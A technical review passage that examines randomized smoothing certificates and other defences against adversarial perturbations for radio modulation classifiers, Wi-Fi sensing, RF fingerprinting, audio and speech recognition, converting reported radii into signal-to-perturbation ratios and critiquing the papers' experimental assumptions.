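### Do the guarantees hold for a whole wireless system?

Two recent papers question whether such certificates are of much use in wireless systems. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler object that it is hard to set a meaningful bound on the attacker's perturbation. Their objection is fair against any claim that a receiver is secure, since the path-loss example shows how quickly an ordinary transmitter exceeds the certified limit. But the certificate does not require that bound in advance, and it gives the engineer a limit to judge against the site, the likely attackers and the power at which a detector would flag them.

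Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) make a broader argument in *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses*, a survey of semantic communication, in which learned encoders and decoders transmit the meaning of a message rather than its exact bits. They write that the assumptions behind randomized smoothing and similar methods "rarely hold end-to-end in wireless systems", because transmit power, spectrum and timing, rather than an abstract norm, constrain real attackers, and because fading and bandwidth vary with time. The system also adapts, by retransmitting or changing its data rate, so its later inputs depend on its earlier outputs.

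The objection to norms is weaker for radio than for other fields, because the ℓ2 norm measures energy and the channel gain relates it to transmit power. The survey proposes instead defining the permitted perturbations by a range of SNR or a limit on error vector magnitude, which is the length of the error in a received signal relative to the length of the signal. Error vector magnitude is nearly the same quantity as $R/\|x\|_2$, so a radius of 0.061 corresponds to an error vector magnitude of about 6 per cent if the engineer measures both at the same point in the receiver. If the attacker's spectrum and timing are limited, the ℓ2 certificate still holds but is conservative, because the ball includes perturbations that the attacker cannot produce.

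Adaptation is a more serious problem, because a certificate covers only one decision on one window. If a wrong or missing answer changes what the radio transmits next, a proof for the whole system has to cover more than the classifier and follow the effects through later windows. A spectrum monitor that listens and reports fits the conditions of the theorem much more closely than a link that adjusts itself in response to the classifier. The survey recommends attaching a certificate to each output at run time, along with the conditions under which it is valid and a fallback for when they don't hold. For a modulation classifier, those conditions would include the converter's range, the measured SNR and the largest perturbation that the certificate covers.

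## What experiments on radio classifiers have shown

Kim and colleagues tested noise augmentation and voting with the VT-CNN2 classifier on the RML2016.10a dataset. Zhang and colleagues later added a low-pass filter in *Filtered Randomized Smoothing*. Both papers give noise levels only as numbers such as 0.001, and the second also gives attack strengths this way. Readers need to know the length of a typical signal window before they can judge whether a certificate covers an attack.

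### The length of an RML2016.10a window

The earlier estimate of about 0.1 came from a single figure in the attack study by Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler. A table in *Filtered Randomized Smoothing* allows a closer estimate. For each modulation, it lists the signal-to-perturbation ratio after a low-pass filter and how much of the signal and of the perturbation the filter removed. From these, the ratios before filtering work out to 14.6 dB for GFSK and wideband FM (which have constant amplitude), 15.3 dB for 16-QAM and 64-QAM, and 15.7 dB for AM-SSB. If the attack had the same length for every modulation, these differences come from the windows.

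The pattern is consistent with scaling each window so that the magnitudes of its 128 samples sum to 1. A constant-amplitude window then has a norm of $1/\sqrt{128}=0.088$, and a window with varying amplitude has a somewhat larger norm. Gaussian noise scaled the same way would be 1.05 dB stronger than a constant-amplitude signal. The AM-SSB windows in this dataset have a nearly flat spectrum, like noise, and are 1.1 dB stronger than the GFSK windows. The conversions below use a norm of 0.088, which is within about 1.5 dB of the actual norm for every modulation.

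On this scale, even noise of σ = 0.005 on each number is almost as strong as the signal, because the whole window has an energy of only 1/128, spread over 256 numbers.

### Noise augmentation and a vote of 20

Kim and colleagues trained VT-CNN2 on half of the dataset and tested it on the other half, at an SNR of 10 dB. They added $k$ noisy copies of every training window and varied σ and $k$ separately. The table shows what their noise levels mean for a window received at 10 dB, assuming σ applies to each I and Q value.

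| σ | Added noise relative to signal | SNR after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −14.8 dB | 8.8 dB |
| 0.005 | −0.9 dB | 0.4 dB |
| 0.01 | 5.2 dB | −5.3 dB |

With $k=10$, the networks trained at σ = 0.001 and σ = 0.005 were more accurate than the original at every attack strength tested. Stronger noise lowered accuracy. Lower noise levels protected better against weak perturbations, and higher levels against strong ones. With σ fixed at 0.001, adding more copies made the network more robust but lengthened training.

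Kim and colleagues attribute the lack of any accuracy loss to the small training set, which has fewer windows than the network has weights. If they are right, extra copies of any reasonable kind would reduce overfitting, so part of the improvement may have little to do with adversarial attacks. They also don't report whether they recomputed the perturbations for each retrained network. Perturbations designed for the original network would be weaker against a retrained one.

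The voting test used the network trained with $k=20$ and σ = 0.001, and drew 20 noisy copies of each attacked window. For one window, the vote split 14–6 and the classifier abstained. For another, the attack had changed the predicted class from 64-QAM to 8PSK, but the network classified all 20 noisy copies correctly as 64-QAM.

The test produces no radius. If Kim and colleagues had calculated one, 20 unanimous votes at 95 per cent confidence could have certified at most $1.08\sigma$, or 0.0011, which is a PSR of −38 dB, or about 1/6,700 of the signal's energy. More votes would not have helped much because the noise is so weak. Even 100,000 unanimous votes at σ = 0.001 and α = 0.001 certify a radius of only 0.0038, or −27 dB.

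The recovered label may also be due more to the attack than to the defence. One of the attacks in the paper searches for the weakest perturbation that changes the label, which leaves the window just across a decision boundary, where light noise can push it back. An attacker using slightly more power could move the window further across, and the same vote would then return the wrong class. Two windows are too few to show how often either outcome occurs.

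### Filtered randomized smoothing

*Filtered Randomized Smoothing*, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the military communications conference MILCOM in 2024, uses a difference between the spectra of signals and attacks. Clean RML2016.10a signals have most of their energy at low frequencies, while the perturbations from two standard attacks, PGD and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), spread over a wider range. A low-pass filter should therefore remove more of the attack than of the signal. FGSM changes every input number by the same amount in a single step, with each sign chosen to raise the loss.

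They used a second-order Butterworth filter, whose gain at frequency $\omega$ is

$$G(\omega)=\frac{G_0}{\sqrt{1+(\omega/\omega_c)^{4}}}.$$

The gain is close to $G_0$ below the cut-off $\omega_c$ and falls steadily above it. The chosen cut-off of 20, on a scale where 64 is the highest frequency in the window, gave the best accuracy under attack.

The receiver can filter the signal before or after adding the smoothing noise, and the paper has a theorem for each order. If the receiver adds the noise first, the filter is part of the base classifier and the usual radius formula applies. If the receiver filters first, the vote certifies a radius $R_{\text{rs}}$ around the filtered window. The certified radius around the unfiltered window is $R_{\text{rs}}/L$, where $L$ is the largest factor by which the filter can increase the distance between two inputs.

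Adding a filter does not by itself increase the radius in either theorem. A Butterworth filter with $G_0=1$ passes the lowest frequencies unchanged, so $L$ is 1 and the two radii are equal. Zhang and colleagues note that a smaller $L$ can increase robustness but reduce accuracy. Lowering the gain reduces $L$, but it also weakens the signal relative to the smoothing noise. Halving the gain has exactly the same effect as doubling σ.

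A filter can still increase the radius indirectly by making the votes more consistent. With the cut-off at 20, it passes only about a third of the energy of white noise, so the smoothing noise that reaches the network is about 4.6 dB weaker. If the filter preserves the signal, $p_A$ may rise. But noise-trained networks can also learn to ignore frequencies that carry no signal, so experiments are needed to measure how much the filter adds.

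### What the filter removed

The paper's own table suggests that the spectra differ only modestly. At a cut-off of 5, much lower than the one finally used, the filter reduced the perturbation's energy by an average of 2.5 dB, so more than half of that energy was in the same narrow band as most of the signal. A perturbation spread evenly over all frequencies would have lost more than 10 dB.

The filter improved the signal-to-perturbation ratio for ten of the eleven modulations, by 1.3 dB on average, but worsened it by 6.8 dB for AM-SSB. Above a cut-off of about 15, the filter removed similar shares of the signal and the perturbation, so the ratio can have changed only slightly at the chosen cut-off of 20.

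Yet Zhang and colleagues report that combining the filter with Gaussian noise raised accuracy under attack by an average of 19.37 per cent for FGSM and 18.21 per cent for PGD, apparently in percentage points. Adversarial training and noise augmentation helped against the weakest attack, of length 0.005, but lost most of their effect against longer ones, while the filtered system kept its advantage.

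A likely explanation is that the attacks were aimed at a different classifier. The paper does not state that the attacker computed gradients through the filter and the noise. If the perturbations came from the undefended VT-CNN2, the filtered and retrained network faced only a transferred attack, which is much weaker. In the experiments by Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler, VT-CNN2 kept 17 per cent accuracy against an attacker who knew its weights and 44 per cent against one who knew only its design. That 27-point difference arose without any defence and is larger than the gain credited to filtered smoothing.

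An attacker who knows about the filter can account for it in the attack with almost no extra computation, because a filter is a linear operation with a simple gradient. The attacker can handle the random noise by averaging the gradient over many draws. Until someone runs that attack, the gains of 18 to 19 points are evidence of resistance only to an attacker who is unaware of the defence.

### How small the certificates are

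For certification, Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per window and α = 0.001. They found the best balance of robustness and accuracy at a noise level of 0.001, which they call σ in some places and the variance in others. The two readings give very different certified radii.

If 0.001 is the standard deviation of the noise, 10,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of at most $3.2\times0.001=0.0032$. If it is the variance, σ is 0.032 and the limit is 0.10, but noise of that strength has about 33 times the energy of the signal. A radius of 0.10 also exceeds the norm of a typical window, so an attacker could cancel the signal completely within it. Cancelled windows look the same whatever their original modulation, so correct certificates of that size could exist for only one modulation.

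The smaller value is therefore much more plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper's mention of 0.01 and 0.02 as examples of the radii at which it measures certified accuracy. With σ = 0.001, certified accuracy at both radii would have to be zero. With σ = 0.032, a radius of 0.01 would require the right answer on 62 per cent of noisy copies at an SNR of −15 dB, where the signal gives a classifier little information. Rescaling the windows before adding noise could resolve the conflict, but the paper doesn't mention it.

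The attack strengths are also ambiguous. The earlier study by Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler used ε for the largest change to any single number. In *Filtered Randomized Smoothing*, ε limits the ℓ2 norm, and the reported power ratios support this. Changing each of 256 numbers by 0.005 would give a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.08, almost as large as the signal's, whereas the table lists perturbations 15 dB weaker than the signal. If ε is an ℓ2 norm, the attacks and the certificates are measured on the same scale.

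| Perturbation or radius | Length | PSR |
|---|---|---|
| Largest radius from Kim and colleagues' 20 votes | 0.0011 | −38 dB |
| Largest radius from 10,000 votes, σ = 0.001 | 0.0032 | −29 dB |
| Weakest attack on the filtered classifier | 0.005 | −25 dB |
| Attack of medium strength | 0.015 | −15 dB |
| Strongest attack in the spectral analysis | 0.03 | −9 dB |

Even a unanimous vote at σ = 0.001 certifies a radius smaller than the weakest attack in the accuracy experiments, so no window in the study could have been certified against the attacks that the filter appeared to resist. Certifying a window against an attack of length 0.01 with 10,000 unanimous votes would require σ of at least 0.0031, which puts the smoothing noise only 5 dB below the signal.

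According to the paper's abstract, filtered smoothing is significantly more accurate than ordinary smoothing. For certified accuracy, however, the paper reports that ordinary smoothing "consistently outperforms other models" and that filtered smoothing does better than the adversarially trained networks. These results do not show that the filter increases certified accuracy over smoothing alone.

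### Ignoring part of the spectrum completely

A filter can contribute more to a certificate if the proof accounts for which frequencies contain the perturbation's energy. When the receiver filters before adding noise, the classifier's answer is certified not to change as long as the filtered perturbation is shorter than $R_{\text{rs}}$. Dividing $R_{\text{rs}}$ by $L$ assumes that the whole perturbation lies at the frequencies the filter passes best. An engineer who knows that an interferer transmits mostly outside the band can instead compare the filtered length with $R_{\text{rs}}$ directly and certify against a stronger interfering signal.

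Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, developed the extreme version of this idea for images. They first find the $p$ directions in which the training images vary most. The classifier keeps only an input's components in those directions, adds Gaussian noise to them, converts the result back into an image and classifies it. If the columns of $U$ are the kept directions, which are perpendicular and of length 1, and the vote certifies a radius $R$, then the answer is the same for every perturbation with

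$$\|U^{T}\delta\|_2\le R.$$

The perturbation can have any length in the discarded directions, because the classifier never receives that part of it. The certified region is therefore a ball in the kept directions and unbounded in the discarded ones.

For an RML2016.10a window, the same method could keep the 41 frequencies from −20 to 20, which account for 82 of the 256 numbers, and discard the other 87 frequencies. Interference confined to the discarded frequencies could not change the answer at any power, provided it didn't overload the receiver before the projection. The smoothing noise would also have 4.9 dB less energy at the same σ, because it would have fewer coordinates. The receiver could add the noise before or after the projection, because the kept components have the same distribution either way.

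The extra protection disappears against an attacker who knows which frequencies matter, because that attacker can put all the energy in the kept band, where the limit is still $R$. Pfrommer and colleagues found radii in the kept directions similar to those from ordinary smoothing.

Their main measure, the volume of the certified region, does not show how much power an informed attacker needs. Volume grows very rapidly with the number of unlimited directions, and on CIFAR-10 the median volume was about $10^{1202}$ times that of ordinary smoothing. The directions they discarded matter for an undefended network. Attacks confined to low-variance directions succeeded about as often as ordinary PGD when allowed to change each pixel by roughly four times as much.

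The projection reduced accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 85.8 per cent with 450 of 3,072 directions, compared with 87.8 per cent for ordinary smoothing. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it was 91.4 per cent with 150 directions, compared with 92.6 per cent. A radio version would need more care, because limiting signals to a band that suits most modulations could remove much of a wideband signal, as the filter did with AM-SSB.

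### A benchmark for Wi-Fi sensing

Smoothing has been tested more broadly in Wi-Fi sensing, which detects people from their effect on radio waves. A Wi-Fi receiver regularly estimates how the channel changes the amplitude and phase of each subcarrier, one of the narrow frequency bands that carry the data. Movement in the room alters these estimates, called channel state information, and a network can learn to recognise an activity or a person's walk from them.

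Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, compared five kinds of network on four datasets, two for recognising activities and two for identifying people. In each pair, one dataset comes from a controlled laboratory and the other from homes and offices with commercial devices. The attacks used APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, to change the channel estimates just before classification, at PSRs from −40 to −5 dB.

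At −10 dB, an attacker who knew the network succeeded on 59 per cent of inputs in both activity-recognition datasets, compared with 11 and 1 per cent for identification. However, any wrong activity counted as a success, whereas the attacks on identification had to produce a chosen wrong person, which is harder. The comparison therefore does not show that identification is inherently more robust, although Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that it is.

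They also restricted the perturbations to shapes that a real channel could plausibly produce. The restricted attack had to vary smoothly over time and across subcarriers, and to match the correlation between antennas. Average success rates over all attack strengths fell sharply for activity recognition:

| Dataset | Unrestricted attack | Restricted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Activity, laboratory | 53.5% | 27.1% |
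| Activity, homes and offices | 75.4% | 19.3% |
| Identification, laboratory | 8.2% | 7.0% |
| Identification, homes and offices | 2.2% | 5.4% |

In the last row, the attack success rate rose from 2.2 to 5.4 per cent when the perturbations were restricted. The unrestricted attacker could have used every restricted perturbation too, so the optimiser must have missed some that would have worked. Some of the fall in the other rows may also reflect a harder search rather than better security. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes did not transmit the attacks over the air, so the restrictions only approximate a real channel.

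An ℓ2 certificate covers any perturbation whose ℓ2 norm is within the certified radius, whether or not the perturbation is restricted in other ways. The benchmark's defence results are percentages averaged over the five networks. Both defences were trained for −20 dB, but the attack was at −10 dB.

| Defence and measure | Activity, laboratory | Activity, homes and offices | Identification, laboratory | Identification, homes and offices |
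|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training: clean | 95.2 | 84.4 | 95.8 | 97.6 |
| Adversarial training: attacked | 36.3 | 9.0 | 99.9 | 98.5 |
| Smoothing: clean | 93.7 | 77.8 | 96.5 | 99.6 |
| Smoothing: attacked | 28.6 | 22.5 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| Smoothing: certified | 82.1 | 39.1 | 82.5 | 86.1 |

Neither smoothing nor adversarial training protected activity recognition well. Smoothing did better in homes and offices and worse in the laboratory, but results varied so much between networks, with standard deviations of up to 41 points, that the averages are weak evidence of which defence is better. Some identification scores are higher under attack than on clean inputs. That cannot happen if both scores count correct answers over the same inputs, so the scores under attack probably count failed attacks or leave out inputs the network already misclassified.

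The certified figures need the most caution. For laboratory activities, 82.1 per cent of inputs had a certificate, but accuracy under attack was 28.6 per cent. If both numbers describe the same voting classifier, the certificates must cover perturbations much smaller than those used in the attack. Otherwise, at least 82.1 per cent of answers would have stayed correct.

The mean certified radius was 0.59, and each laboratory input has 85,500 numbers. If the radius applies to inputs scaled to unit variance, a typical input has length 292, so the certificate reaches a PSR of about −54 dB. On that scale the attack had length 92, more than 150 times the radius. This conversion is rough. The units are uncertain because the paper's smoothing formula sets negative values to zero, which would erase about half of a normalised input. The paper also omits σ, the number of votes and the confidence level.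 All five networks had the same mean radius to two decimal places, which suggests that the votes were unanimous and the radius was the largest that the number of votes allowed.

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes consider smoothing the stronger defence overall, partly because it offers a certificate. These figures support that judgement for very weak perturbations, but not at −10 dB.

The benchmark's timing results can be used to estimate how long voting would take on a small device. On the laboratory activity data, a simple fully connected network would take an estimated 1.12 milliseconds per run, and LeNet, a small convolutional network, 446 milliseconds. The paper gives no times for voting, but at these speeds 100 runs would take about 0.11 seconds for the fully connected network and 45 seconds for LeNet. The fully connected network needs more memory than LeNet, 42.8 MiB against 12.4, but it may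 be the best starting point for this task because it is the fastest to smooth and was the hardest to attack on average.

### Noise training in RF fingerprinting

RF fingerprinting identifies a transmitter from small imperfections in its hardware. Yuan and Sahay (2025), in *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting*, reversed the usual roles, so that the transmitter perturbs its own signal to avoid recognition and an eavesdropper tries to recognise it anyway. The eavesdropper decides whether a signal comes from one of five trusted Wi-Fi devices or one of 25 others. It trains on recordings from four days and is tested on recordings from a fifth.

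One of Yuan and Sahay's baselines is "Gaussian smoothing", for which they cite Kim and colleagues. It adds Gaussian noise to the training signals, at the strength that gave the best test accuracy. Yuan and Sahay describe no vote over noisy copies of the input and no certified radius, so this is noise augmentation rather than randomized smoothing. Compared with their proposed method, the baseline was slightly more accurate on clean signals but less accurate once the perturbation reached a PSR of about −20 dB. Without any defence, accuracy began to fall at a PSR of about −35 dB and dropped as low as 20 per cent under PGD.

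The proposed method classifies a spectrogram, which shows how the signal's frequency content changes over time. The perturbations fell mostly at high or low frequencies, while the classifier relied on the middle frequencies. Accuracy stayed near 80 per cent in one setting where the eavesdropper's network had a different design from the one the transmitter attacked.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds. The paper's accuracy, precision and recall on clean signals imply that about 77 per cent of the test signals belong to one class, so an eavesdropper who always guessed that class would score about 77 per cent.

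Yuan and Sahay also let the transmitter design its perturbation against the spectrogram classifier itself, a test that *Filtered Randomized Smoothing* lacks. Accuracy fell to a low level as the perturbation grew. The gap between the frequencies of the attack and those of the useful signal arose because the attack targeted an ordinary network. A low-pass filter is vulnerable in the same way, since the attacker can move energy into the band it passes.

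### Denoising without a certificate

Liu and colleagues tested their denoising defence on the RML2018.01A windows with an SNR of 10 dB, using a residual network as the classifier. During training, their denoiser receives mixtures of a clean window $x$ and Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$,

$$x_t=t\,x+(1-t)\,\varepsilon,$$

and learns to recover $x$. In use, it treats the received window as a mixture with a fixed value of $t$, the start time, and cleans it in one step. The receiver adds no noise of its own and takes no vote.

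A low start time makes the denoiser remove more, including details of the signal. The table gives accuracy in per cent for several start times. MIM is PGD with momentum, AutoAttack combines four attacks, and DeepFool searches for the shortest perturbation that changes the label. The numbers after PGD, MIM and AutoAttack are the largest permitted change to each I or Q value.

| Start time | Clean | PGD 0.1 | PGD 0.2 | MIM 0.2 | AutoAttack 0.1 | DeepFool, 5 steps |
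|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 37.7 | 39.0 | 36.7 | 28.8 | 32.3 | 34.2 |
| 0.80 | 53.5 | 45.0 | 38.6 | 25.8 | 41.0 | 50.5 |
| 0.85 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 37.1 | 22.8 | 46.7 | 60.1 |
| 0.90 | 80.4 | 37.9 | 34.1 | 19.2 | 49.3 | 71.5 |

Liu and colleagues chose a start time of 0.85 as a compromise for an unknown attack. Raising it to 0.90 would gain ten points of accuracy on clean signals and lose four against the weaker PGD attack. At 0.85, the smallest relative gain they report over adversarial training under PGD is 20.58 per cent, which is only six or seven points of accuracy. The difference is much larger against DeepFool, where the denoiser reaches 60.1 per cent accuracy and adversarial training reaches 30.2. Training the denoiser took 1.21 hours on a graphics card, compared with 14.68 hours for adversarial training.

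Several results suggest that the attacks targeted the classifier without the denoiser. At a start time of 0.70, the weaker PGD attack did no harm. At 0.85, AutoAttack, which was designed as a demanding test, did less damage than plain PGD with the same limit. MIM did the most damage, which Liu and colleagues attribute to how well its perturbations transfer between models. An attacker who knew about the denoiser could compute gradients through it, since it is an ordinary network that runs once. The paper does not report such a test, so its figures may overstate accuracy against an informed attacker.

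The same denoiser could support a certificate through denoised smoothing. If $\varepsilon$ has unit variance, the training mixture equals $t$ times a window with added noise of standard deviation $\sigma=(1-t)/t$. An engineer would therefore only have to multiply each noisy copy by $t$ before denoising it. A start time of $t=0.85$ corresponds to $\sigma=0.18$ and a largest radius of 0.56 with 10,000 votes. If the samples have an average power of 1, the window has an L2 norm of 32, and the certificate covers perturbations up to at most −35 dB relative to the signal. Starting at 0.70 would raise this limit to −27 dB, but it would require the heavier denoising that left only 37.7 per cent accuracy on clean signals.

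## Certificates for audio, time series and sensor signals

Before an audio classifier receives a recording, software usually resamples it, cuts or pads it to a fixed length, adjusts its level and converts it to spectral features. An engineer can add the smoothing noise at any of these stages, and the certificate applies to the signal at that stage. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (Park, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) compares noise on the waveform, noise on the features, and noise on the waveform followed by clipping or rescaling.

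### A ball of features is not a ball of waveforms

The usual features are log-mel energies. The software divides the recording into short overlapping frames, measures each frame's energy in frequency bands spaced roughly as human hearing separates pitches, and takes the logarithm of each energy. Park and colleagues use 64 bands and start a new frame every 160 samples, so one second of sound at 16 kHz becomes about 6,400 numbers.

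Adding noise to these features certifies every feature array within the radius, but that set does not match a ball of waveforms of any size. Flipping a waveform's sign moves it by twice its own norm and leaves every band energy unchanged, so the feature ball includes some very distant waveforms. It also excludes some very close ones, because the logarithm magnifies changes in quiet bands. If a band holds a ten-billionth of a frame's energy, a perturbation 80 dB weaker than the frame can raise that share a hundredfold. This moves the feature by 4.6, while the largest feature radius that Park and colleagues' settings allow is 0.064.

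Extending the certificate back to the waveform requires a proven bound on how much the conversion can magnify a change in the waveform, as with gain control in a radio receiver. Adding a constant to each energy before taking the logarithm makes that bound smaller, because it limits the magnification in quiet bands.

*Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) adds noise to the internal sound representation of models that listen and speak at the same time. At σ = 0.25, the largest certified radius in that representation is 0.616, which is the limit for 1,000 unanimous votes at α = 0.001. The paper equates this radius with a perturbation of about −26 dB at the input. The attacks it tests range from −20 to 0 dB, so the certificate covers none of them.

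### Radii set by the number of votes

Park and colleagues tested a small convolutional network on two sets of real recordings. Speech Commands has one-second clips of spoken keywords in 12 classes, and ESC-50 has five-second clips of environmental sounds. They scaled every clip to a root-mean-square (RMS) level of 1, trained with waveform noise of σ = 0.005, and certified with 10,000 votes at α = 0.001. The table gives results for the lowest and highest of their four noise levels.

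| Dataset | σ | Correct with a positive radius | Median radius | Median radius as PSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech Commands | 0.0025 | 92.25% | 0.007996 | −83.98 dB |
| Speech Commands | 0.02 | 92.10% | 0.063972 | −65.92 dB |
| ESC-50 | 0.0025 | 68.70% | 0.007996 | −90.97 dB |
| ESC-50 | 0.02 | 65.53% | 0.063972 | −72.91 dB |

Every median radius is 3.2σ, the largest radius that 10,000 votes can certify. At least half of the clips used for each median therefore had a unanimous vote, so the median reflects the number of votes rather than the classifier's robustness.

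Park and colleagues point out that the same radius has a different meaning in the two datasets because the clips have different energies. With an RMS level of 1, a clip's energy equals its number of samples, which is 16,000 for Speech Commands and 80,000 for ESC-50. This fivefold difference is 7 dB, so clip length explains the whole gap.

All these radii are tiny. For a recording with an RMS level 20 dB below full scale, rounding the samples to 16 bits adds an error about 81 dB below the signal, which is larger than either median radius at σ = 0.0025. Published attacks are much stronger. For example, Carlini and Wagner's attack on a speech recogniser, a standard test in this field, used perturbations 30 to 40 dB below the speech. Even the weakest of these has about 400 times the energy that the keyword certificates cover at σ = 0.02, though the comparison is only rough because the attack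 targets a different task.

The certificates are small mainly because the noise was weak. At σ = 0.02, the noise was 34 dB below the signal, and keyword accuracy was almost the same as at σ = 0.0025. By the formula relating PSR to the noise level, certifying a one-second clip at a PSR of −40 dB requires a unanimous vote at an SNR of about 8 dB. The experiments did not use noise nearly that strong, so they do not show how large a useful audio certificate could be.

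When noise with σ = 0.02 was added to the log-mel features instead, the network certified 68.42 per cent of ESC-50 clips, compared with 65.53 per cent for waveform noise. On Speech Commands, it certified 91.59 per cent with feature noise and 92.10 per cent with waveform noise. These results do not show which method is better, because σ is not comparable between the two spaces and the ESC-50 results varied by about three points between runs.

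### Clipping and rescaling after the noise

Many audio programs limit samples to the range from −1 to 1. If the software clips each noisy copy before classifying it, clipping becomes part of the base classifier, as a filter does, and the certified ball is still a ball of waveforms. However, the certificate applies only to the classifier with clipping. This follows from Park and colleagues' derivation, although they later describe clipping as changing the set of certified perturbations.

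At σ = 0.0025, clipping lowered the share of recordings classified correctly with a positive radius from 92.25 to 80.05 per cent on Speech Commands and from 68.70 to 53.70 per cent on ESC-50. The combined change from noise and clipping had about 272 times the norm of the noise alone on Speech Commands, and 231 times on ESC-50. Almost all of that change is damage to the signal itself, because a recording with an RMS level of 1 has many samples outside the permitted range. On Speech Commands, the change had about two-thirds the norm of the recording. Scaling the recordings to a lower level would avoid most of this distortion.

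Rescaling each noisy copy back to an RMS level of 1 changed the length of the perturbation by less than 0.01 per cent. The target level must be the same for every clip. Taking it from the clean clip would make the base classifier differ from clip to clip, which violates the theorem's assumptions. A deployed system also never has the clean clip.

Park and colleagues recommend that every audio certificate come with six pieces of information:

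- what it covers: the waveform classifier, the feature classifier, or a classifier that includes later processing;
- the point at which the noise enters;
- how and when the software sets the gain;
- the raw radius;
- the radius relative to the signal;
- any clipping, rescaling or other processing after the noise.

Their own results suggest adding the clip length, the number of votes and the share of clips at the ceiling.

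### Speech recognition, where every vote can differ

A speech recogniser returns a sentence, so a simple majority vote rarely works. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, found that with noise 15 dB below the speech, 100 noisy copies of a recording typically produced 100 different transcriptions.

Olivier and Raj voted on words instead, using ROVER, a method that the US standards institute NIST introduced in 1997 to combine several recognisers. ROVER aligns the transcriptions by the time at which each word occurs, then picks the most frequent word at each position. Its running time grows faster than the number of transcriptions, so they used 16. They also fine-tuned the recogniser on noisy speech for one pass through the data. For recognisers that an engineer cannot retrain, they cleaned each noisy copy with a standard speech-enhancement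 filter.

The table shows results for DeepSpeech2, a widely attacked speech recogniser, as each part of the defence is added at σ = 0.02. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the number of words in the correct sentence. The last column gives the attack strength needed to make the recogniser output a sentence chosen by the attacker.

| Defence | Error rate, no attack | Error rate, PGD at −25 dB | PSR needed for a chosen sentence |
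|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 100% | −27 dB |
| Noisy training | 13% | 83% | −15 dB |
| Noisy training, one noisy copy at test time | 19% | 64% | −8 dB |
| Noisy training, 16 copies merged | 14% | 60% | −8 dB |

Training on noisy data and adding noise at test time provided nearly all the protection. Merging the transcriptions mainly recovered accuracy on unattacked speech. The attackers in these experiments, unlike those in several of the radio studies, knew the defence and averaged their gradients over 16 noisy copies. In one comparison at −35 dB, that averaging raised the error rate from 29 to 34 per cent.

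Olivier and Raj conclude that their strongest defence resists every attack that uses inaudible noise. This is reasonable for attacks that try to make the model transcribe a chosen sentence, since those needed a loud perturbation, but too strong for attacks that only try to cause errors. Olivier and Raj consider perturbations more than 20 to 25 dB below the speech hard to hear, yet with perturbations 30 dB below the speech, the best-defended DeepSpeech2 still had an error rate of 46 per cent.

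None of these gains is certified, but Olivier and Raj proved that a certificate is possible. The engineer picks a reference transcription and an error limit $k$, and a noisy copy passes if its transcription is within $k$ of the reference. Each copy either passes or fails, so the two-class theorem applies. If a share $p$ of noisy copies passes, more than half will still pass under any perturbation with $\ell_2$ norm below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

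The guarantee applies to individual noisy transcriptions, not to the merged one. Suppose 51 per cent of the transcriptions have three wrong words in ten and pass the test, while the other 49 per cent match the attacker's sentence exactly. If the wrong words in the passing group are spread evenly across positions and match the attacker's words, the attacker's word gets about 64 per cent of the votes at every position. ROVER then returns the attacker's sentence even though most transcriptions passed the test.

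Olivier and Raj computed no certificates, because each recording would need tens of thousands of runs of a large model. The radii would also have been small. At σ = 0.02, their noise was mostly 7 to 11 dB below the speech, and 10,000 unanimous votes on a ten-second recording at 16 kHz would certify a PSR of about −51 dB. Olivier and Raj suggest that center smoothing, Kumar and Goldstein's method for classifiers with a distance defined between outputs, might give tighter bounds on the error rate.

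### Recognising the speaker

Speaker recognition has a single answer per recording, so it suits smoothing better. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Villalba and colleagues, 2021) tested a network that identifies which of 40 speakers is talking. The attack is PGD with a limit on the change to each sample of a waveform scaled to the range −1 to 1. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and "noisy training" means fine-tuning the whole network with Gaussian noise of up to σ = 0.3.

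| Training | Noise at test time | Clean | PGD, limit 0.001 | PGD, limit 0.01 | PGD, limit 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 100.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary | σ = 0.2 | 87.3 | 85.3 | 82.2 | 9.5 |
| Noisy | none | 99.4 | 17.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Noisy | σ = 0.2 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 97.7 | 18.9 |
| Noisy | σ = 0.4 | 92.5 | 93.1 | 91.9 | 44.8 |

Adding noise at test time gave a lot of protection, and training on noisy data recovered most of the clean accuracy lost to that noise. Noisy training alone gave little protection. The ordinary network stayed fairly accurate under the noise because its training data already included background sounds and reverberation.

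Joshi and colleagues call their defence randomized smoothing, but they classified only one noisy copy of each recording because more copies did not improve accuracy. A certificate requires a vote over many copies, so they have none. Their results suggest that such a vote would certify a useful radius. If the classifier identifies the right speaker from one noisy copy 98 per cent of the time at σ = 0.2, the right speaker would also receive 98 per cent of the votes on average. The test recordings average about 3.7 seconds, or 60,000 samples, so a change of 0.001 to every sample has an ℓ2 length of 0.245. Certifying a radius of that length requires the right speaker to receive at least 89 per cent of the votes. With an average of 98 per cent, at most 18 per cent of recordings could fall below that share.

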